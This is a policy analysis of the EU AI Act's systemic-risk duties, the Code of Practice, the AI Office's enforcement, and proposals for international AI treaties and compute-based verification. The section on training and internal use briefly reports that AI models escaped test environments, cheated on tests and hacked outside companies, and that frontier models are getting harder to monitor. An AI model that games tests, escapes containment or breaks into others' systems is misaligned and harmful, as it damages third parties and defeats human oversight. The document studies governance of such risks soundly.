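The stricter duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. For a common type of model, a rough estimate of the total is

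$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just above the threshold.

A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and a regulator can compare it with the number of chips the developer used. But it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can also change the threshold as technology develops. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks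 high-impact capabilities.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. It then has four continuing duties:

- It must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model.
- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
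- It must protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack.

All providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless their models pose systemic risk.

The Act does not require providers to get permission before they train or release a model, and it does not forbid any level of capability. The European Defence Community treaty, by contrast, would have required a licence before weapons research could begin.

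### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is too much. Independent experts filled in these details in a Code of Practice, with about a thousand people and organisations taking part in the drafting. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is specific to models with systemic risk.

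A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework explaining how it will measure risks and which it will accept. It must consider four risks in every case: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before release it sends the AI Office a report on the model. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators. If there is a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model, the company must send a first report within five days.

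The Code also contains the closest thing in EU law to a conditional pause. Signatories agree to go on developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria and makes the judgement itself. The AI Office can challenge a framework it thinks too lax, and probably only such a dispute will show how much the commitment constrains companies.

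While the Code was being drafted, Benifei (2025) and other negotiators of the Act urged Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to reject any version that did not protect health, safety, rights and democracy (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). Meta refused to sign the final version, complaining that it went beyond the Act, PPC Land reported in July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

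Providers can choose whether to sign the code of practice, but the legal duties apply either way. A provider that does not sign must explain to the AI Office how it will comply by other means, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This gives companies a reason to sign, because signatories know in advance what the regulator expects.

### Does the Act reach training and internal use?

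The duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, but some of them concern what happens long before that. The European Commission tried to resolve this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that a provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends, if it can foresee that the model will cross the threshold.

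Under the guidelines, some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market. The duties apply if a company uses a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If a company keeps its best model private but uses it to run the customer service it sells in Europe, the Commission would count that model as on the market. The Commission probably would not count the model if the company's engineers used it only to study ideas for future models.

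| What the developer does | Do the systemic-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to the model in the EU | Yes, and they extend back to its training |
| Trains a model that it plans to sell in the EU | The Commission expects notification and risk assessment during training |
| Keeps the model private but relies on it for a service sold in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Keeps the model private and uses it only for research | Probably not |
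| Tests an unreleased model, which escapes and attacks a company | Disputed |

The hardest case for frontier development lies between the third and fourth rows. A developer might use a private model to write code and produce training data for the next model, which it sells in Europe. The private model has contributed a great deal to that product, but it is debatable whether it was "essential" to providing it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the Act more narrowly. The risks could be serious whether or not the Act covers the private model, since a model that helps to build its successors may be more capable than anything on sale.

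Recent accidents have made the last row a practical question. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The two models were trying to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

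Some lawyers think the Act does not cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly disagreed. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

That reading of the text is generous, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and a company whose agent breaks into someone's servers has not supplied their owner with anything. The Commission has a better argument if the escaped model, or an earlier version of it, was already on sale in Europe, because the duties then last for the model's whole life, including later tests. The exemption for pre-market testing also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the drafters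 were thinking of planned trials, not of agents that leave their test environment without permission.

A company that trained a very capable model in California and used it there only for research would owe the AI Office nothing.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the AI Office held technical talks with providers. Such talks are still its first choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

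If talks are not enough, the AI Office can formally request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in July 2026, including rules on access through the kind of interface that software companies use. Before that, officials depended on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested.

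The Commission can then tell a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market or recalled. It has no express power to stop a training run. An order to reduce a risk might affect how a company trains its next model, but the company could challenge the order in court.

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains:

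$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03 \times T,\ \text{€15 million})$$

For a provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, which equals about eleven days of sales. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The limit for banned practices such as social scoring is 7%, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so the same company could be fined up to €1.4 billion. It is odd that this is more than twice the maximum fine for failing to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. One explanation is that lawmakers had already judged the banned practices unacceptable, while the duties on models were new and disputed.

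The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It does not first have to prove that the model is dangerous.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

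In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, which were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

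On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen gave a reason for the new questions. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Officials had been better informed about the first cases, telling reporters in July that both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public, according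 to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Punto Informatico calls these requests an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. The Commission appears to have gone no further by early December. News reports and legal commentary on the requests don't mention any model evaluation under the new powers, corrective order or fine.

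Four months is a short time for a regulator, but frontier AI can change a lot in that period. The July incidents raise a further difficulty because they took place before the Commission's powers began on 2 August. The companies already had a duty to report the incidents, but they could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what they did before then.

### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

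Critics object that the Act relies too much on providers' own statements. The provider calculates its computing power, chooses many of the tests and decides whether an event was serious enough to report. In November 2026 the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter about this, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

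Under the Act, a company risks a fine for false or misleading answers. Its staff can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build on its model can file complaints. The Code's outside evaluators are a further check, though the provider usually selects them. Like regulators in many industries, Euratom starts from what companies declare, but it also sends inspectors. The AI Office has no inspectors routinely present where companies train models, and Virkkunen's remark about the press suggests that the Office's information is incomplete.

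The AI Office also has few staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to Stan. Virkkunen told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reports that the Commission said at the end of July it was adding 38 more. These figures may count different groups, but all are small compared with the staffs of the companies the office supervises. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

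The Commission responds that it can draw on outside expertise. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This helps with technical judgement, but less with the slow work of reading every provider's reports and following up each incident, which requires permanent staff. However, there are only a handful of frontier developers, so even a team of 40 could examine each fairly closely if it did little else.

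### Pressure from Washington

American officials have opposed European rules on AI since Donald Trump returned to office. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and that spring the US mission to the EU asked the Commission to drop the Code of Practice. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. McNeil reports that Europe's recent large antitrust fines on American technology companies have also annoyed Trump.

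The Commission published the Code anyway and has since questioned the two best-known American developers. This is some evidence that it can withstand the pressure, but a fine of several hundred million euros would be a harder test than a letter with questions, which has little consequence in Europe or the United States.

Removing a leading model from the European market would be harder still, and not only because of Washington. European companies and public bodies depend heavily on American software, so removing the model would hurt them as well as the provider. Providers may therefore doubt that the Commission would ever use its most severe power. Still, the EU is a large market, and few providers would want to risk losing it. A temporary restriction on one new model would also do far less damage than a ban on everything a company sells.

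### Costs at home and the amendments of 2026

European companies have pressed for weaker rules too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone much of the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold European firms back while American and Chinese competitors moved ahead.

The argument is weaker for the most capable models than for the rest of the Act. Very few European companies train models above the threshold. Mistral is the main example, and it signed the Code the same summer. A European firm that builds on an American model gains from the duties, because the provider has to test the model and explain its limits. The November open letter also argued that enforcement would help European companies. The harm to Europe would be greater if developers delayed releasing their best models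 there, or if the rules discouraged a European competitor from training a larger model. Nobody has yet measured either effect well.

The companies had more success with the rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them, and the EU adopted the change the following July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) explains that technical standards were late, states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance was more burdensome than expected. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing moved to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys moved to August 2028.

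The amendments also made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The AI Office gained the power to inspect premises and impose recurring penalties when it supervises certain AI systems, including those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The delay did not change the duties for models with systemic risk or the Commission's powers over their providers.

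Yet the EU can loosen its commitments quickly. The delay took less than eight months from proposal to adoption and needed only a qualified majority of governments and a majority in Parliament, whereas every party must ratify a change to the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI Act therefore binds each government that might want to shield its own developer, but it does little to stop governments from relaxing the rules together. Exempting some models would not even require a new law, because the Commission can raise the 10^25 threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.

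## Binding the states where frontier AI is developed

Most frontier AI developers work in the United States or China, which belong to neither the EU nor the Council of Europe. No European court has authority over either government, and neither depends on European money. But Europe controls access to a large market and to the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. In autumn 2026, its leaders also began to press for a global agreement.

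### Why binding a company is easier than binding its government

The EU can bind an American company without the US government's consent. A developer that wants to sell a model in France has to obey the AI Act, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. The company can escape the rules by giving up its European customers.

Binding the United States would take a treaty in which it promised to limit training by every developer on American soil, including companies that sell nothing in Europe and the government's own laboratories. It would also have to keep the promise when a rival seemed to be catching up. Fining a company does not commit its government to any of this, and a government that resents the fine can retaliate with tariffs or forbid its companies to comply. Since 1996, the EU's own "blocking statute" has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including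 some on Cuba.

Rules on companies can still change what their government wants. A developer that has to test its models for Europe anyway loses little if its own country requires the same tests. It may even gain, because competitors that don't sell in Europe would then have to run the tests too.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described this process in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*. Companies adapt a product to EU rules and then sell the same version everywhere, because keeping two versions costs more. Some then lobby their own governments to adopt the European rule. The EU thereby sets standards abroad without negotiating them. Bradford gives five conditions for this: a large market, a capable regulator, a preference for strict rules, a target that cannot move away, and a product that is hard to split into versions for different markets.

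The EU's market is large enough to matter to any company that relies on subscriptions, but companies do withhold products from it. In 2024 Meta excluded companies based in the EU from the licence for its new Llama models that handled images, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Meta gave those models away, so it lost little revenue. A developer that charges for access would lose more, and would be more likely to delay a release than to cancel it.

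The EU has given its regulator strong legal powers but few staff. It also has the strictest rules on frontier models, though its commitment to strict rules is less certain than when Bradford wrote. Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the EU's turn towards deregulation could reduce its influence abroad. The 2026 amendments fit her warning only partly, because they delayed the rules on high-risk systems but did not change those on frontier models.

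Training does not meet the condition that the regulated activity cannot move elsewhere. Bradford observed that rules on consumer goods work because consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave. A company that wants European customers has to sell in Europe, but it can train its models in Texas. If it uses a model only for its own research, that model has no European customers for the EU to cut off.

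Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether it is hard to make different versions of an AI model for different markets, and Schwab and colleagues summarise the arguments on each side. Christoph (2026) contrasts AI with data protection, where companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data and had no reason to keep weaker ones for other markets. With AI, a company can use the same trained model everywhere while writing full risk reports for Europe and minimal ones elsewhere. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so signatories will find it too expensive to customise them for each market.

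Both are probably right, but about different duties. A company can write a risk report for Brussels without changing its model. But a developer that has trained a model to refuse help with biological weapons has little reason to train another with weaker safeguards for American customers. Filters that block dangerous requests are an intermediate case, because a company can switch them on country by country. The Brussels effect could therefore spread European tests and some safeguards to models sold elsewhere, but it would give Europe much less control over whether a company starts a training run.

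### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the call in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She promised to invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". In the remarks quoted in Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), she asks for a slower pace and leaves the companies in charge of it, although the article presents this as support for a pause.

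Von der Leyen also announced joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on early warning, AI security, and the evaluation and verification of advanced models. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that these steps amounted to partnerships and a meeting, although she had warned that adversaries would soon have models capable of unprecedented hacking.

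*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying in the same speech that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. Europe would therefore lose little from a slowdown, but it is also a weaker negotiator because it cannot offer to hold back leading developers of its own in return. Members of the European Parliament gave her plans a mixed response, and Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to how few of the leading developers are European.

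Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who attended the speech, had proposed a global "technology stability" body that week, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). His model was the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries and central banks monitor the world's financial system and make recommendations. The board has no legal power over its members, but it persuaded them to write its standards into their own laws, which made the largest banks hold more capital against losses. The United States and China are both members.

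Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That is more ambitious than the work of the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine individual banks. The new board would need either companies' cooperation or a law in each country where they operate.

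On 22 September about 20 governments, including Canada, Finland, Norway, Germany and Turkey, proposed in a joint statement at the United Nations that member states "explore creating an international institution" to set standards and enable verification (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The institution would also convene governments when models crossed certain capability thresholds. The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A week later Virkkunen told a conference in Brussels that the EU would keep pursuing an international agreement despite American opposition.

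On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

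The table compares what these initiatives ask for, and of whom.

| Initiative | Commitment | Who would make it | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's talks with developers | To slow down voluntarily | Companies | Invitation announced |
| EU work with Canada and the UK | To cooperate on testing and verification | The participating governments | Partnership announced, no treaty |
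| Statement at the UN | To explore a new institution | About 20 governments | The United States opposes it |
| Technology Stability Board | To have models tested before release | Not settled | Canada still seeking partners |
| EU push for a global agreement | Not settled | Ideally all major powers | Under discussion in the G7, the G20 and the UN |
| White House accord | To adopt internal controls and outside audits | Six American companies | Signed, voluntary |
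| US–China dialogue | To talk and report incidents | The two governments | Announced, with no limits on training |

Europe has no part in the two arrangements that directly involve American companies or the American government. Neither arrangement sets a limit that an outsider could enforce.

### Washington after the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters worried about AI and data centres. The European Commission saw this as an opportunity to push for global AI rules, according to the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026). In Uuk's summary of the article, von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss such rules, though it would take time.

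The new Congress can do little about a treaty while the president opposes one, because only he can negotiate it. Ordinary laws are also hard to pass. *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) points out that the Democrats lack the 60 votes normally needed in the Senate. Trump has also threatened to veto laws regulating AI, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Friendlier Congress, restless president* predicts that Democrats will be friendlier towards Europe but have limited interest in constraining foreign policy.

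Bertoldi and Buti expect more from individual US states. Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Georgia elected Democratic governors who had campaigned against data centres and may now restrict them. California already has a law on frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Europe could align its tests with laws like California's so that companies don't have to do similar work twice. It could not make a treaty with a state, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

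China's government can control its own companies more easily, because it can order them to stop without waiting for a legislature. But its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt development that a company keeps to itself, so they leave much the same gap as the EU's rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Beijing evidently wants a role in global AI rules, but that is only weak evidence that it would let foreigners inspect its data centres.

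### Three designs for a treaty

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies, from scientific panels to joint laboratories. Most would not bind governments to limit what their companies develop. The designs that come closest to doing so borrow from nuclear diplomacy or trade.

Researchers most often propose an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, 13 of which hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The agency cannot punish a state itself, but if the board finds a violation, it can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An AI version would have a serious weakness, because the United States and China are permanent members of the Security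 Council and could each veto sanctions against themselves.

Other proposals offer countries benefits in return for restraint, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did. It let five states keep nuclear weapons, while the others gave them up in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, describes two such proposals. "NPT+" adapts the treaty, combining limited access to advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of the benefits. "Chips for Peace" follows "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Its members would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits of AI widely and withhold essential inputs from states that did not join. Either proposal could attract European governments that want access to the best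 models. But unless the limits also bound the United States and China, such a bargain would mainly restrain countries that are behind in AI.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met a common standard. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. The United States does something somewhat similar in aviation. It assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and if a country fails, its airlines cannot open new routes to American airports.

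This is the closest of the designs to European practice, because it makes market access depend on a state's laws as well as a company's conduct. It also lets each government inspect its own companies, which the US and Chinese governments would find easier to accept than foreign inspectors. The main problem is enforcing it against the United States. If the United States were not certified, a European ban on its imports would cut off software that Europe depends on, so the threat would be less credible than it would be against a smaller country.

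In 1946 the United States proposed a far more drastic measure, the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study in Hatz's review concludes that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A training limit that froze the current ranking of AI developers would invite the same objection from China.

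Smaller AI powers have made a similar complaint about companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected when Amodei asked the US government to relax competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety. He accused a few Silicon Valley firms of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them", CityNews reported.

### What inspectors would have to see

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five sets of security agreements and concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none. After joining it, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that employed over 50,000 people, which Western governments understood only after two of its scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. By contrast, the START treaties let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's nuclear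 sites at short notice, and earlier disputes were settled diplomatically.

Inspection powers have limits too. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors can detect cheating, but governments still have to decide what to do about it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state can demand an inspection of another member with 12 hours' notice, and the target cannot refuse. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Russia protected it in the Security Council. Russia stopped American nuclear inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

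Hatz finds wide agreement that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons, because software is easy to hide, changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. The main counterargument is that inspectors should look at hardware. The number of chips a developer needs for a training run is roughly

$$n = \frac{C}{u \times r \times t}$$

where $C$ is the total number of operations, $r$ is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. Take California's threshold of 10^26 operations, a chip capable of 10^15 operations per second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), 40% use and a run of 100 days. The developer would need about 29,000 chips. They would fill a large data centre that draws tens of megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites, electricity suppliers or the chip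 maker's sales records.

Inspectors can find a data center more easily than they can tell what it is being used for. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer millions of customers' questions, and a developer could split a training run between several sites. Some researchers in Hatz's review therefore want technical ways to distinguish permitted from restricted systems before anyone drafts a treaty. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed to train a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips.

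The work that von der Leyen announced with Canada and the United Kingdom could help here. Engineers can develop and test inspection methods on European and Canadian data centres without US agreement, and negotiators would then have a method to put in a treaty.

### European methods applied to four kinds of state

The table gives a judgement of how well each European method would bind a government to limits on frontier AI development.

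| Method | EU member | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional clauses | Unnecessary | Plausible | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| National courts | Strong | Moderate | Moderate, if Congress legislates | Weak |
| Market access | Strong | Moderate | Companies only | A few companies |
| Funding | Strong for poorer members | Slight | None | None |
| Inspection | Strong | Plausible | Only if mutual | Only if mutual, and harder |

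A qualified majority can bind an EU member through ordinary law, so the EU needs no optional clause. The United Kingdom accepted the human rights court's optional clauses in 1966 after years of refusing, so it might do the same for an AI body. The United States accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, with large exceptions, and ended its acceptance in 1986 after Nicaragua sued it. The People's Republic of China has never accepted that court's compulsory jurisdiction, and in 2016 it rejected an arbitration ruling on the South China Sea.

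The one important exception is the World Trade Organization. Both countries joined it to gain access to markets, even though members cannot opt out of its system for settling disputes. But the organisation has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Trade benefits can evidently persuade even a great power to accept judges, but may not stop it from obstructing them later.

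National courts in the EU can apply a clear European rule directly. British courts cannot apply a treaty until Parliament has put it into law, and Parliament can later repeal that law. American courts have a similar limit. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom it had not told of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that American courts could not enforce this judgment without a law from Congress, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August. If Congress passed a law to carry out a treaty, American judges could enforce that law against both companies and officials. Chinese courts can punish a company, but they answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to rule against the leadership.

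Market access binds an EU member strongly because its companies depend on the single market and its government has already accepted the market's laws. The United Kingdom sends about two-fifths of its exports to the EU, and in 2025 it agreed in principle to follow EU food rules in return for easier trade. It might accept AI rules on similar terms. This would matter because Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is American. Market access binds American developers but not their government. It affects fewer Chinese companies, since many sell mainly at home and some publish their models for anyone to download.

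The EU can withhold large sums from its poorer members, as it has done with Hungary. It could exclude British scientists from its research programme, but that would put only mild pressure on the British government. It pays no significant sums to the United States or China, so it cannot put pressure on them in this way.

Companies in every EU state already work under European inspection of nuclear material, and the AI Office can order an evaluation of a model on the EU market. Britain also has experience of European inspection, since Euratom inspectors worked at its nuclear sites for decades. The United States has admitted foreign inspectors when it received the same right in return. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket plant in Utah while Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk in Russia. China lets international inspectors check its chemical industry but has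 never opened its nuclear arsenal to them. An AI agreement would require access to technology that the United States and China both regard as strategic, so each would want to inspect the other's data centres. Europe could supply neutral inspectors, but only the two governments could grant each other that access.

### Who controls Dutch lithography

Every frontier developer depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that chip makers use to print the finest patterns on silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's leading AI chips. In theory, a government that controlled the machines could demand limits on training in exchange for supplying more.

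The EU maintains a common list of sensitive exports, but each member state decides on licences, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML can export its machines. The United States has great influence over those decisions. After American lobbying, the Netherlands stopped ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older types. The US government then restricted two more models itself, on the basis of their American parts, until the Dutch government took over their licensing in 2024. ASML's light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego, so the US government could also stop production of the machines.

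Governments usually coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia, a member, has blocked updates to the arrangement's lists, which has pushed other governments to act outside it.

The Netherlands already uses its chipmaking machines as leverage over China by banning exports of the most advanced ones. It could offer to relax the ban in return for Chinese limits on AI training, but Washington would almost certainly object, and China might take the machines and later break the agreement. The ban also gives China a strong reason to build its own machines.

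ASML's lithography machines are close to unusable as leverage over the United States. If ASML refused to supply TSMC, developers could keep using the chips they already own, and the construction of new factories would slow only a year or more later. The refusal would also damage European industries that need the same chips and provoke the United States, which supplies parts to ASML and much of Europe's defence. ASML could instead stop servicing installed machines, which would take effect faster but cause even more damage. Lithography is more useful as one part of a joint system in which the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and the United States track where advanced chips go, though the American government would have to want that system too.

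### A coalition without Washington and Beijing

If neither great power will join, other governments can still make an agreement among themselves. The best argument for doing so is that a later treaty would need institutions that take years to build. Chatham House, a London think tank, concludes in research cited by Schwab and colleagues that global coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where it can build on existing institutions. A coalition that already had common definitions, trained evaluators and tested methods of verification could act quickly after such a crisis. It would have little to build on at present, since only 22% of the relevant provisions in the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are legally binding.

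A coalition would also be a bigger market. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea have more than 700 million mostly wealthy inhabitants, and a developer could not easily ignore them all. After the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) proposed a wider group including Brazil, India and Indonesia. If these governments required the same tests before a model went on sale, they would strengthen the Brussels effect where it already works.

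Canada has led such an effort before. In 1996 it invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines without waiting for the largest military powers. More than 160 states eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the United States hardly used these mines after 1991.

The landmine treaty also supports the opposing case, because it shows that a powerful state outside an agreement can lead members to leave it. Russia never joined the treaty, and after it invaded Ukraine, its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland no longer felt safe without mines. All five left between December 2025 and February 2026.

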